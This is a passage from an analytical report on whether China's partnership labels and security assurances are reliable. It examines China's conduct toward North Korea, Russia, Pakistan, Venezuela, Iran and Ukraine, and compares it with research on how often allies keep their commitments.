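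Chinese protection may also have made the nuclear programme safer to pursue. Beijing's greatest fear in Korea is that the regime will collapse, which could send refugees across the border and bring American troops up to it, so North Korea could expect China to limit any punishment. China did support tougher sanctions in 2016 and 2017, and relations cooled, according to KBIA's *Xi gives North Korea's Kim lavish welcome in Beijing, pledges closer ties* (2026). But Parton and Byrne say that Beijing never enforced the sanctions rigorously and loosened them after 2018. EFE found no mention of denuclearisation in China's 2025 white paper or in the statements from Xi's June visit, although China's ambassador in Seoul says China's position has not changed. In December China received Kim with full honours while he was still expanding his arsenal.

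South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, when American troop withdrawals made it doubt its ally. Unlike the North, it dropped the programme after Washington threatened to reduce its support. The threat worked because the South believed that the United States might leave. China protects North Korea largely in its own interest, which makes the protection fairly dependable but gives Beijing little leverage. If China wanted its promise to keep a state from building frontier AI, it would have to make the protection conditional on restraint, and the state would have to believe that China could withdraw it without much harm to itself.

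## What has China done for partners at war or under attack?

No foreign army has invaded North Korea since it signed the 1961 treaty, so nobody knows whether China would fight for it today. Four states that China already called partners have fought wars or been attacked since 2022. Russia has fought Ukraine, Pakistan has fought India, and the United States has attacked Venezuela and Iran. China owed none of the four military help and is not known to have sent troops to any of them. The help it did give ranged from vital economic support for Russia during the war to strongly worded statements for Venezuela.

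### Russia since February 2022

Russia, which holds a partnership title China gives no other country, invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, twenty days after its "no limits" declaration with China. Because Russia was the attacker, its case is better evidence of how China sustains a partner through a long war than of how China would protect a partner under attack.

Chinese officials avoided calling Russia's war in Ukraine an "invasion". China abstained when the United Nations Security Council and then the General Assembly voted on resolutions against the war, and in April 2022 it voted against suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council. On the first anniversary of the invasion, the Chinese foreign ministry published a twelve-point paper on the war that began with respect for the sovereignty of all countries but did not call for Russia to withdraw.

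China's main contribution to Russia has been trade. By Chinese customs figures, trade between the two countries rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024, before slipping in 2025. Russia became China's largest supplier of crude oil, providing about a fifth of its imports. China also benefited, because its refiners got much of that oil at a discount and its carmakers took over a market that Western companies had left.

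The trade includes dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. American officials said in April 2024 that about 90 percent of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023 and nearly 70 percent of its machine-tool imports in the last quarter of that year came from China. Russian arms factories need both. The officials had an interest in making China look bad, but independent researchers using customs records have also found that Russia depends heavily on Chinese suppliers.

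China says it does not arm either side in the war in Ukraine and controls its exports of dual-use goods. In October 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies that it accused of helping to make a Russian long-range attack drone. In April 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, accused China of supplying Russia with gunpowder and artillery, which Beijing denied. Nobody has published proof that the Chinese government ordered the delivery of complete weapons.

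China sent Russia no soldiers, although North Korea did, and China has not recognised Russia's annexation of Crimea or other Ukrainian regions. After the United States threatened in December 2023 to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's war industry, many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments, and China's exports to Russia fell for a time in 2024.

### Pakistan in May 2025

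Pakistan is China's original all-weather partner. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. The two countries fought with aircraft, missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May.

China's foreign ministry called the Indian strikes "regrettable" and asked both countries for restraint. Foreign Minister Wang Yi was warmer towards Pakistan in calls with his counterpart, Ishaq Dar, saying that China supported Pakistan in defending its sovereignty. He also called India's national security adviser on the day of the ceasefire. China was then repairing relations with India after their 2020 border clash, which gave it a reason not to sound like a party to the war.

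China's weapons mattered far more to Pakistan than China's statements did. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China supplied 81 percent of Pakistan's arms imports from 2020 to 2024. These included the J-10C fighter, which Pakistan first received in 2022, and the long-range PL-15 air-to-air missile it carries. Pakistan said its J-10Cs had shot down several Indian aircraft, including French-made Rafales. American officials told Reuters that a Pakistani J-10 had shot down at least two Indian jets. India later admitted losing aircraft, without giving a number, and said it had destroyed Pakistani aircraft too.

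Pakistan already had these weapons when the fighting began, so Beijing did not have to make a difficult decision during the four days of war. It had agreed to sell the aircraft years earlier, when doing so was easy and carried no risk of a clash with India. For a state unsure whether its partner will be loyal in a crisis, equipment it already has is worth more than a promise to send some.

India also accuses China of helping Pakistan during the fighting. On 4 July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of the Indian army, said that Pakistan had been getting "live inputs" from China about Indian deployments. As evidence, he said that Pakistani officers had known during talks between the two militaries which Indian units were ready to act. He also accused China of using the conflict to test its weapons. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, called the suggestion of outside support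 factually incorrect. A Chinese spokeswoman described defence cooperation with Pakistan as normal and not aimed at any third party, but did not directly address the accusation.

Singh's claim is plausible, since China has the satellites and has long cooperated militarily with Pakistan, but he published no evidence that others could check. As an Indian general, he also had reason to explain a bruising air battle by pointing to a second, stronger opponent. Munir would not have wanted to share the credit with China.

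China continued to support Pakistan after the ceasefire. In June 2025 it rolled over $3.4 billion in loans to Pakistan, and Pakistan's government announced that Beijing had offered it 40 J-35 stealth fighters, early-warning aircraft and new air defences. Pakistan's defence minister later played down talk of the fighters. China did not send forces or publicly endorse Pakistan's strikes on India.

### Venezuela in January 2026

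Venezuela became an all-weather strategic partner in September 2023, when President Nicolás Maduro visited Beijing. It was the only Latin American country with that status, according to The Straits Times' *Will US capture of Maduro affect Chinese investment in Venezuela?* When Xi Jinping met Maduro in Moscow in May 2025, he said China would "firmly support Venezuela in safeguarding state sovereignty". In August the United States began gathering ships and aircraft in the Caribbean. In mid-December Wang Yi told Venezuela's foreign minister that China opposed all forms of intimidation, but he announced no measures, as El País' *La caída de Maduro pone a prueba la relación de China* notes.

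On the evening of 2 January 2026, Maduro met Qiu Xiaoqi, China's special envoy for Latin America, in Caracas and praised the two countries' ties. Hours later, American forces bombed the city, seized Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. According to El País, neither the Chinese government nor its state media had reported the meeting.

About eight hours after the first explosions, the Chinese foreign ministry said it was deeply shocked and condemned the use of force against a sovereign state. On 4 January it demanded the couple's immediate release and an end to efforts to overthrow the government. China made a similar statement at the United Nations on 5 January, according to ChinaFile's *How Will China Respond to Maduro’s Capture?* (2026). China is not known to have followed the statements with sanctions, arms deliveries or any other measure against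 the United States.

Between 2007 and 2015, China lent Venezuela more than $60 billion against future oil deliveries, but it cut new lending sharply when Venezuela's oil production and economy collapsed. After the United States imposed sanctions on Venezuelan oil, China became the main buyer, taking 55 to 80 percent of the country's exports in many months between 2023 and 2025, according to Reuters calculations cited by El País. Venezuela depended on this trade much more than China did, because Venezuelan oil made up only about 4 percent of China's oil imports.

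Venezuelan forces also had Chinese radars and training jets. The Washington Post reported in October 2025, citing American government documents, that Maduro had written to Xi asking for more military cooperation and faster radar production. There is no public sign that new equipment arrived before the raid.

The raid was over in a few hours, so China could not have sent help in time. It had four months to act beforehand, while American ships were gathering, but its known response in that period was verbal.

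The aftermath also fits a partnership built around money. Delcy Rodríguez, who became interim leader after Maduro's capture, had signed a 2024 agreement with China to protect the two countries' investments in each other. Beyond The Horizon, a Belgian think tank, estimated shortly before the raid that Venezuela still owed China about $12 billion. Jiang Shixue of Shanghai University, explaining his government's position sympathetically, told The Straits Times that Beijing's greatest concern would be the effect on its investments, and he did not mention the fate of its partner.

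### Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had been a comprehensive strategic partner of China for nine years, one level below the all-weather group. Wang Yi condemned the Israeli attack in a call with his Iranian counterpart and said China supported Iran in defending its rights. China then joined Russia and Pakistan in proposing a Security Council resolution for a ceasefire.

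China is not known to have given Iran any material help during the twelve days of fighting. Inés Arco, who studies East Asia at CIDOB, a research institute in Barcelona, told El País that China's support had not gone beyond rhetoric. She concluded that China presents itself as an economic partner rather than a security one. In September 2025 China and Russia tried to delay the return of United Nations sanctions on Iran, but only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for their resolution.

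### Iran in the war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, beginning a much longer war. A ceasefire in April did not hold reliably. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, but it soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route that once carried about a fifth of the world's oil. American bombing resumed in July and stopped again on the 25th. By 1 December the United States was blockading Iranian ports and escorting tankers while Iran tried to close the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

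China condemned the February attack on Iran within hours. At the Security Council on 10 July, its deputy representative, Sun Lei, urged the parties to preserve the ceasefire and called dialogue the only viable way to settle the nuclear question (China Military, *China urges parties to uphold ceasefire, advance talks on Iran nuclear issue*, 2026). Jiang counts dozens of calls by Wang Yi and a tour of the region by the envoy Zhai Jun, and argues that Beijing used its position as Iran's biggest oil customer to press Tehran for flexibility. If so, China's help for Iran included persuading it to make concessions.

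Material help is harder to establish, and the best-documented part is components. The Wall Street Journal obtained Iranian customs data showing about 1,300 air shipments of dual-use goods from China to Iran's defence ministry in the first half of 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*. The goods included motors, satellite-navigation devices and other electronics. The number of shipments doesn't show how much each one contained or whether Chinese officials approved them. But a defence ministry at war probably wasn't buying motors for civilian use, and a trade of this size would be hard for Beijing to overlook.

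In July, three unnamed sources told Reuters that Iran had agreed to pay $60 million to $70 million for 300 to 400 Chinese-made shoulder-fired air-defence systems through an intermediary company in Hong Kong (The Straits Times, *Iran to get Chinese shoulder-launched missile systems in weeks, sources say*). They said the first deliveries would fly from Urumqi in western China and cross Pakistan. China's foreign ministry called the report "completely groundless", and Pakistan's military denied any part in it. The sources warned that quantities and dates could change, and no public evidence shows that the weapons arrived. Missiles of this kind can threaten helicopters and drones but not high-flying bombers, so even full delivery would not have protected Iran's nuclear sites.

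The most serious allegation is that data from Chinese satellites has improved Iran's aim at bases and at ships in the Strait of Hormuz. CNN reported this in September, citing four people familiar with American intelligence assessments. In July an Iranian missile had killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The United States had already imposed sanctions on three Chinese satellite companies in May, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. China rejects the accusations, and its spokesman Guo Jiakun accused critics of exploiting the war "to throw mud at China".

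American officials did not know whether Beijing had ordered the help or was only allowing it, and some doubted that it was helping at all, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese satellite intel helped Iran target US bases, track Hormuz ships*. CNN's sources also credited Russian support and the experience Iranian crews had gained in months of fighting, according to NDTV's *China's Satellite "Helping Hand" Makes Iran's Drones Deadlier*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in July that nothing China had done had changed the course of the conflict. Washington was preparing for Xi's visit at the time and may have preferred not to make an issue of China's role.

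According to an earlier report, Iran was close to buying Chinese anti-ship missiles before the war. *What the Iran War Reveals About the Limits of Chinese Power* (2026), a Fair Observer article by the risk consultant Daniel Wagner, suggests that the prospect of the sale hastened the American attack. That is speculation about American motives, but late arms deals do carry this danger, because they give an adversary a reason to strike before the weapons are ready.

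Wagner also wrote, a week into the war, that China had done nothing beyond its first statement. Judging by the later reports, that was too harsh, but China sent no acknowledged weapons and no naval escort for Iranian tankers. In December 2026 its ambassador in Tehran, Cong Peiwu, told reporters that China would support Iran's "legitimate" positions at the International Atomic Energy Agency and was ready to share its development experience, according to ABNA's *Američko-izraelski napadi ometaju saradnju Irana i IAEA-e*. He also noted the partnership's tenth anniversary.

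### The record side by side

| Partner and label | Event | What China said | What it supplied | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: comprehensive strategic partnership of coordination for a new era | Invaded Ukraine, February 2022 | Abstained on condemnation; called for talks | Trade worth $245 billion in 2024; dual-use goods. *Alleged, denied:* gunpowder and artillery | Troops; acknowledged weapons; recognition of annexations |
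| Pakistan: all-weather strategic cooperative partnership | Four-day conflict with India, May 2025 | Support for Pakistan's sovereignty; restraint by both sides | 81 percent of arms imports in 2020–24, mostly before the conflict; loan extensions. *Alleged, denied:* live intelligence | Troops; endorsement of Pakistan's strikes |
| Venezuela: all-weather strategic partnership | US forces seized its president, January 2026 | Condemnation; demand for his release | Earlier loans, oil purchases and some equipment; no known help in the crisis | Any known practical response |
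| Iran: comprehensive strategic partnership | Israeli and US attacks, June 2025; war from February 2026 | Condemnation; calls for a ceasefire | Oil purchases; mediation; dual-use parts recorded in customs data. *Reported, denied:* shoulder-fired missiles and satellite data | Troops; naval escort; acknowledged weapons |

### Rank or interest?

Partnership labels did not reliably predict support. Of the two all-weather partners, Pakistan did well and Venezuela got the least of the four countries. Iran, which ranked lower than Venezuela, appears to have received more, at least in the longer war. Russia's special title fits its treatment, but Beijing could have given Russia the title because it already valued the country.

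China's own interests are a better guide. But an analyst can always find an interest after the event that matches what China did, so a fair test has to use facts from before the crisis, such as oil imports. Fair Observer puts Iran's share of China's seaborne crude imports at about 13 percent in the year before the war, roughly three times Venezuela's share of its total imports. Oil is consistent with the difference between China's treatment of Iran and Venezuela, but not with its treatment of Pakistan, which sells China no significant amount of oil and trades far less with it than Russia does.

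Security explains the case of Pakistan better. Russia and Pakistan both border China. Russia is a nuclear-armed counterweight to the United States, and Pakistan keeps much of India's army occupied. In July 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that Wang Yi had told the European Union's foreign policy chief that China could not accept a Russian defeat, because the United States might then turn its full attention to China. Beijing has not confirmed the remark, but its conduct is consistent with it. In comments on Iran published by NDTV, Howard Zhang places Russia at the core of Beijing's hierarchy and Pakistan in a privileged security tier, with Iran below them.

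China's support also depends on whom the partner is fighting. Venezuela and Iran faced the United States, which can hurt China through tariffs, sanctions and its navy. Wagner argues that when the war with Iran began, Xi prioritized his coming summit and trade truce with Trump. Pakistan's opponent was India, which has far less power to punish China. In the Russian case, Chinese banks pulled back when Washington threatened them directly.

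Four cases cannot fully separate these explanations, because the two partners that border China are also the two that were not fighting the United States. On either explanation, Venezuela's high partnership rank did not help it. The Gulf states that might afford frontier AI sell China a great deal of oil but do not border it, so if they were attacked, their position would resemble Iran's more than Pakistan's.

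When Washington complains, Beijing can deny much of the help it allegedly gave in these wars, because that help moves through private companies or consists of goods with civilian uses. This limits the risk to China, and the help may still be useful on the battlefield, but it does little to prevent an attack, because help that an adversary does not expect cannot deter it. The United States has no defence treaty with Ukraine either, but by January 2025 it had openly given the country more than $60 billion in military aid.

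### Beijing's defence

China tells its critics that it never promised to fight. Its published agreements with these partners support this, since none obliges it to fight, and El País makes the same point about Venezuela's all-weather title. China did not clearly break a published obligation to its partner in any of these wars.

China can also claim that its restraint did some good. At a summit in France on 17 June 2026, Trump thanked China for staying neutral, saying it could have sent an oil ship with destroyers on each side. Jiang takes this as evidence that China is powerful without having to show it, and credits Chinese diplomacy with helping to bring about that month's memorandum. A Chinese convoy might well have led to a clash between two nuclear powers. But thanks from the country that was bombing Iran are a poor measure of China's partnership with Iran, and the memorandum collapsed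 within weeks.

The defence is weaker on what China said. Xi told Maduro that China would "firmly support" Venezuela's sovereignty, but when American forces removed Maduro, that support consisted of statements. A careful lawyer would not have relied on the phrase, but governments use such phrases partly because audiences at home and abroad will read more into them than they contain, and Maduro seems to have encouraged Venezuelans to do so. If Beijing benefits from that impression in peacetime, it is fair to give it some of the blame when the impression proves wrong.

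### How often do formal allies fight?

Formal allies do not always fight either. The first statistical studies of whether states joined their allies' wars, published in the 1980s, found that they did so in only 27 and 23 percent of cases. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for Norway's defence research establishment, traces how the estimates have changed since then.

In 2000 the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell argued that the early studies had counted many allies as breaking promises they had never made. Some alliances require only consultation or neutrality, and some apply only to attacks by a named enemy or in a named region. The three checked what each treaty required and whether the war had triggered it. On that basis, allies kept their commitments 74.5 percent of the time between 1816 and the end of the Second World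 War. Leeds again found a rate of about 75 percent in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003).

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), and the share of commitments that states kept fell to 50 percent. The drop came from the years after 1945, when states kept only 22 percent of the commitments tested by war, compared with 66 percent before. Over the whole period, the rate was 41 percent for defence pacts and 37 percent for non-aggression pacts. The lower rate for non-aggression pacts is discouraging for a state that would accept a promise not to attack it in place of a promise to defend it.

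A newer study, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, uses updated data and puts the rate at about two-thirds over two centuries. It finds lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with several members, but attributes the drop in those alliances to a few closely related cases. The post-war figures therefore depend on few events, and counting some of them differently could change the result substantially.

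These figures cannot be compared directly with China's record, because the studies measure whether states did what they had promised, and China had not promised military help in any of the four cases. It did not join the war in any of them. On the lowest estimate, states with a defence pact got what their ally had promised about two times in five. By that comparison, a treaty is clearly better than a partnership label, but it is far from certain to bring help.

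The strict measure also undercounts help from allies that don't fight. Storm notes that on Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data the United States has not fulfilled a single alliance commitment since 1945, although most of its alliances have lasted. One reason is that the method requires an ally to enter the war. When Mao shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States escorted supply convoys and provided air-to-air missiles, and Taiwan kept the islands. American forces did not fight China, so under the strict measure that help would not count. By the same reasoning, China deserves credit for arming Pakistan and keeping Russia's economy supplied, even though it fought for neither.

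### The attacks that never happened

Every count of this kind leaves out the alliances that worked best, because when an alliance deters an attack there is no war to record. Attackers are also likely to choose victims whose allies they expect to stay away, so the alliances that war does test are probably weaker than average. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler argue that alliances in peaceful regions are less likely to break because nobody calls on them, which can make their members look more reliable than they are.

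China's partnerships may also have deterred attacks. In September 2022, seven months into the war in Ukraine, Xi visited Kazakhstan and promised to support its independence, sovereignty and territorial integrity however the international situation changed. Some Russian nationalists had questioned Kazakhstan's borders, and many observers took the remark as a message to Moscow. Russia has not attacked Kazakhstan, but it may never have intended to, and no one can tell how much Xi's promise contributed.

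There is still reason to expect a partnership to deter less than a defence treaty. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, also by Leeds, argues that alliances influence attackers by giving them information about who is likely to intervene, and that this information varies with the agreement. An attacker knows it may face a second army if its target has a defence treaty, but it learns very little from an all-weather label. It can also look up what happened to earlier holders of that label. After Venezuela and Iran, an American president has more reason to expect China to keep its forces out, whereas an Indian general who believes Singh's account will plan for Chinese help to Pakistan.

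## What did China promise Ukraine for giving up nuclear weapons?

Ukraine has been a Chinese strategic partner since 2011, and in one respect it had a firmer claim on China than Venezuela did. It gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and China responded with a written promise that named Ukraine. Of the Chinese promises that have been tested, this one is the closest to a reward for giving up a strategic technology. The test came in 2022, when Russia, a nuclear-armed state, invaded Ukraine and hinted that it might use its nuclear weapons.

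When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, with an estimated 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 strategic bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*. Moscow kept the launch codes, but some Ukrainian politicians wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent against Russia. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia in return for economic support, payment for the uranium in them, and security assurances. Its parliament approved joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 16 November, on condition that the nuclear powers first put their assurances in writing.

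### The statement of 4 December 1994

China issued a one-page statement the day before the United States, Britain and Russia signed a joint memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest. The Chinese Government (1994) gave a negative security assurance, declaring that it would never use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states and that this position "also applies to Ukraine". It also recognised Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and territorial integrity, and said it opposed political and economic pressure in international relations. It did not promise to help Ukraine if another country attacked.

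China promised Ukraine little beyond what it promised other countries. It had long made the same pledge to all non-nuclear states, and in February 1995 it gave Kazakhstan a nearly identical statement that left out the sentence about pressure (Chinese Government, 1995).

Anatoliy Zlenko, Ukraine's ambassador to the United Nations, nevertheless told the Security Council in April 1995 that the Budapest document and the separate French and Chinese statements had played a key role in his parliament's decision (UN Security Council, *3514th Meeting*, 1995). He probably gave China too much credit, since its statement came more than two weeks after the vote.

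### The help named in 1995

Four months later, China added a positive security assurance, meaning a promise to help. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were about to decide whether to extend it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers wanted the non-nuclear members' votes. On 5 April 1995, in *China’s National Statement on Security Assurances* (1995), China promised to act in the Security Council so that the Council would give "necessary assistance" to any non-nuclear state attacked with nuclear weapons and "impose strict and effective sanctions on the attacking State". The promise covered every non-nuclear member of the treaty, including Ukraine, and China added that nobody should read it as an endorsement of using nuclear weapons.

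China thus promised to work for a Security Council decision, which other members could block. The English text it sent to the Council, the Chinese Government's *Statement on security assurances* (1995), is slightly stronger. In it, China undertakes "to ensure" that the Council acts, though no single member can guarantee that.

On 11 April all fifteen members of the Council voted for Resolution 984, which "takes note with appreciation" of the five nuclear powers' statements and describes the possible help in more detail. The text, in the UN Security Council's *Security assurances* (1995), mentions an investigation, measures to settle the dispute and restore peace, and technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian aid. The Council also intended to recommend procedures for claiming compensation from the aggressor. Much of this help would reach a country only after a bomb had exploded there.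 The resolution reaffirmed the right of collective self-defence but did not mention weapons or troops.

Before the vote, Zlenko identified the resolution's main weakness, the veto. He suggested that the permanent members give up their vetoes whenever the Council dealt with the use or threat of nuclear weapons. The resolution did not include this, so a permanent member that attacked with nuclear weapons could still veto help for its victim. India's representative called the draft "riddled with ifs and buts", and Botswana's said that good intentions were no protection against nuclear weapons. Sergei Lavrov, who represented Russia at the time and was its foreign minister when it invaded Ukraine, welcomed the resolution as an important step.

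The same debate shows that China's negative assurance was much better than the others. China promised without exception not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, while Russia and France both kept the right to use them against a non-nuclear state that attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear power.

### The treaty and joint statement of 2013

On 5 December 2013, while protesters filled the centre of Kyiv, President Viktor Yanukovych and Xi Jinping signed a friendship treaty and a joint statement in Beijing. Each document contained one of China's two nuclear promises. *2013 PRC-Ukraine Treaty of Friendship & Cooperation/Joint Communiqué* (Erickson, 2022) reproduces both texts.

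In article 4 of the binding treaty, China promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. It promises help only in the joint statement. Citing Resolution 984 and its own 1994 statement, China promises "corresponding" security assurances there if Ukraine suffers or is threatened with nuclear aggression.

Other articles of the treaty go further than the nuclear ones, because they apply to any threat:

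- Article 2 rules out force, threats of force, and economic or other pressure between the two countries.
- In article 5 Ukraine accepts that Taiwan is part of China, and China supports Ukraine's policies on preserving its unity and territorial integrity.
- Under article 6 neither country may take any action that harms the other's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity.
- Article 7 obliges them to consult immediately, and to work out a response, if a crisis threatens either country's peace, sovereignty or territory.

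Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, before Ukraine or China had ratified the treaty. That month, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution declaring the Crimean referendum invalid, and China abstained. Ukraine's parliament ratified the treaty, which supports Ukraine's territorial integrity, in May 2014, and China's legislature did so in February 2015. Erickson, a China specialist at the US Naval War College, finds it unclear what, "if anything", Beijing did to support Ukraine then. He says the treaty runs until 2038, 25 years after the signing. But article 21 brings it into force only when the two countries exchange ratifications, so its first term should last until at least 2040.

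### Was it a "nuclear umbrella"?

A week after the signing, The Washington Times (2013) reported that Yanukovych had won China's pledge to protect Ukraine "under its nuclear umbrella". Such a pledge would have been extended deterrence, which China had never publicly offered any country.

The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis rejected the story and published a rebuttal on his blog, Arms Control Wonk. In the rebuttal, *A Chinese “Nuclear Umbrella” for Ukraine?*, Dill and Ray argue that the story rested on a bad translation. The newspaper reported that China promised a "nuclear security guarantee", but in the Chinese text China promised "relevant" or "corresponding" assurances, which refers to Resolution 984. All five nuclear powers had made those pledges, and in theory the United States owes Cuba the same help. Dill and Ray add that China has opposed nuclear umbrellas for decades and that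 its 1995 statement lists sanctions as the response to an attack. They expect that China would do little more than protest if someone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

The newspaper's mistake was partly understandable, because the Chinese word *baozheng* can mean either "assurance" or "guarantee". A headline from Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the promise a "nuclear security guarantee", and Phoenix Television in Hong Kong used the word "umbrella". Some Chinese strategists also liked the idea of a nuclear umbrella. The Diplomat reported in 2014 that Major General Zhu Chenghu, a professor at China's National Defense University, thought umbrellas for countries such as Ukraine, North Korea and Iran would discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. But Zhu was describing what China could do, not what it had promised. According to Dill and Ray, Wu Dahui, a Russia specialist at Tsinghua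 University, called the umbrella reading "a pure and simple misinterpretation".

Christian Conroy also argued against a nuclear umbrella in The Diplomat because defending Ukraine with nuclear weapons would break China's pledge never to use them first. It certainly would if Russia had only threatened Ukraine. If Russia had already used a nuclear weapon, China would not be the first to do so, on a literal reading of the pledge. Conroy's stronger objection is that any nuclear threat to Ukraine would probably come from Russia, which China valued far more than Ukraine.

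Dill and Ray have the better case, since neither 2013 document mentions China's nuclear forces. But after Putin raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces in February 2022, The Washington Times (2022) still described the agreement as a promise that China's nuclear forces would protect Ukraine. China never made that promise, so a fairer test is whether it kept the smaller promise it did make.

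### What China did after the invasion

On 3 March 2022, a week into the invasion, a reporter from the Japanese broadcaster NHK asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Ukraine now faced a nuclear threat and whether China would act to protect it. The spokesman, Wang Wenbin, replied that the assurances had "clear limitations on the content and are triggered under specific conditions". He did not say whether Putin's alert met those conditions. The exchange is in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on March 3, 2022* (2022).

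China is not known to have asked the Council to assist Ukraine under Resolution 984. It imposed no sanctions on Russia and criticised other countries' sanctions, while its trade kept Russia's economy supplied.

China did speak against nuclear use. In November 2022 Xi told Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that the world should oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons. China repeated this position, without naming Russia, under "reducing strategic risks" in its twelve-point paper on the war (summarised in Novaya Gazeta Europe, *China introduces plan on political settlement of war in Ukraine*, 2023).

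Xi may have been firmer in private. According to the think tank CEPA, he directly warned Putin during a visit to Moscow in March 2023 not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and the two leaders' joint statement condemned nuclear war. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said in January 2025 that Washington had reason to believe China had told Russia not to use them. In July 2026, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, Zelensky said European leaders had told him that China had given Moscow an ultimatum against using nuclear weapons. His account is third-hand, and he didn't name the leaders.

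If these accounts are right, China's private warnings to Russia may have helped Ukraine more than anything it could have done in the Security Council. Nobody can tell how much the warnings mattered, since Washington had also threatened Russia with severe consequences and Putin may never have intended to use nuclear weapons. Nor did Putin always respect China's wishes. In their March 2023 joint statement, China and Russia said that nuclear powers should not station nuclear weapons abroad, but four days later Putin announced that he would put some in Belarus.

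China may also have helped Russia build the missiles that threaten Ukraine. In January 2026 The Telegraph reported that Chinese supplies to Russia included machine tools for making warheads for the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear weapons. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China’s Position on Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (2026) records the report and Beijing's reply that it neither fuels the war nor exploits it. The commission, which advises the US Congress, is openly critical of China but includes Chinese denials with the accusations.

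### Did China break its promise?

In *China's Broken Promise to Ukraine* (2022), Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American arms control advocacy group, argues that China broke its promise. He points out that the 2013 joint statement covers the threat of nuclear aggression as well as an attack. Putin had raised Russia's nuclear alert level, held nuclear exercises near Ukraine and threatened countries that might help it. Kulacki therefore reads Resolution 984 as obliging China to seek Security Council action, and China's own 1995 statement specified sanctions. He finds China's refusal to send military help understandable, but not its refusal to give rhetorical or economic support.

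The 1995 and 2013 texts mention threats as well as attacks, so China's promise could apply even though Russia did not attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

China has better defences, though Wang used none of them explicitly. Kulacki's description suggests that Putin aimed his warnings mainly at countries that might intervene, so Beijing could argue that Ukraine was not the target. The 1995 statement is also unclear about threats. In it, China promises help for a state that "comes under attack" and sanctions on "the attacking State", and only then says that the commitment applies in case of a threat, though such sanctions make little sense before an attack. Kulacki's word "obliges" is too strong, because the Council only "recognizes" that the nuclear powers will seek action. Russia would have vetoed any such action, as it vetoed the draft resolution against the invasion on 25 February 2022.

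These defences excuse China for not winning a vote, but they don't explain why it did not propose one. Proposing a resolution on nuclear threats alone would have met the 1995 promise, even if the resolution had failed. China's silence at the United Nations therefore looks like a failure to keep the positive assurance, though a lawyer could dispute it. China has kept the negative assurance, which was easy because it had no reason to threaten Ukraine.

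China's record on the treaty's other articles is at least as poor. Article 7 required immediate consultations whether or not anyone mentioned nuclear weapons. The two foreign ministers spoke by telephone within days of the invasion, which might count as consultations, but the two countries announced no joint response, and Xi did not speak to Zelensky until April 2023. Erickson argued early in the war that giving Russia military help would violate article 6. Beijing says it has supplied no weapons, but it is hard to claim that Chinese machine tools for Russian arms factories do not harm Ukraine's security.

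China also owed Russia similar duties under their 2001 treaty. Russia had the higher partnership label. China could not have taken Ukraine's side without damaging its relationship with Russia, and it chose Russia, the partner it valued more. A state accepting a Chinese assurance should therefore ask whether its most likely attacker has closer ties to Beijing than it does.

### Washington, London and Moscow

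In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised Ukraine more than China did. They agreed to respect its borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also gave the familiar positive assurance that they would seek Security Council action if Ukraine faced aggression or a threat of aggression with nuclear weapons. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine.

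Russia's conduct was the worst. It annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia's foreign ministry claimed in 2014 that Russia had given the assurances to Ukraine's "legitimate government", not to the forces that took power after Yanukovych fled. By that argument, any revolution could cancel a security promise, but the memorandum was with Ukraine, not with a particular president.

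The United States and Britain did not attack Ukraine, and they had never promised to fight for it. In March 2014 they met Ukraine's foreign minister in Paris for the consultations that the memorandum provides for, but Lavrov did not attend. They imposed sanctions on Russia, but the United States sent no lethal weapons until 2018. After the 2022 invasion both countries gave Ukraine large amounts of arms, intelligence and training, far more than the memorandum required. In March 2025 the United States stopped its military aid and intelligence for about a week to press Ukraine over peace talks, which the memorandum did not prohibit.

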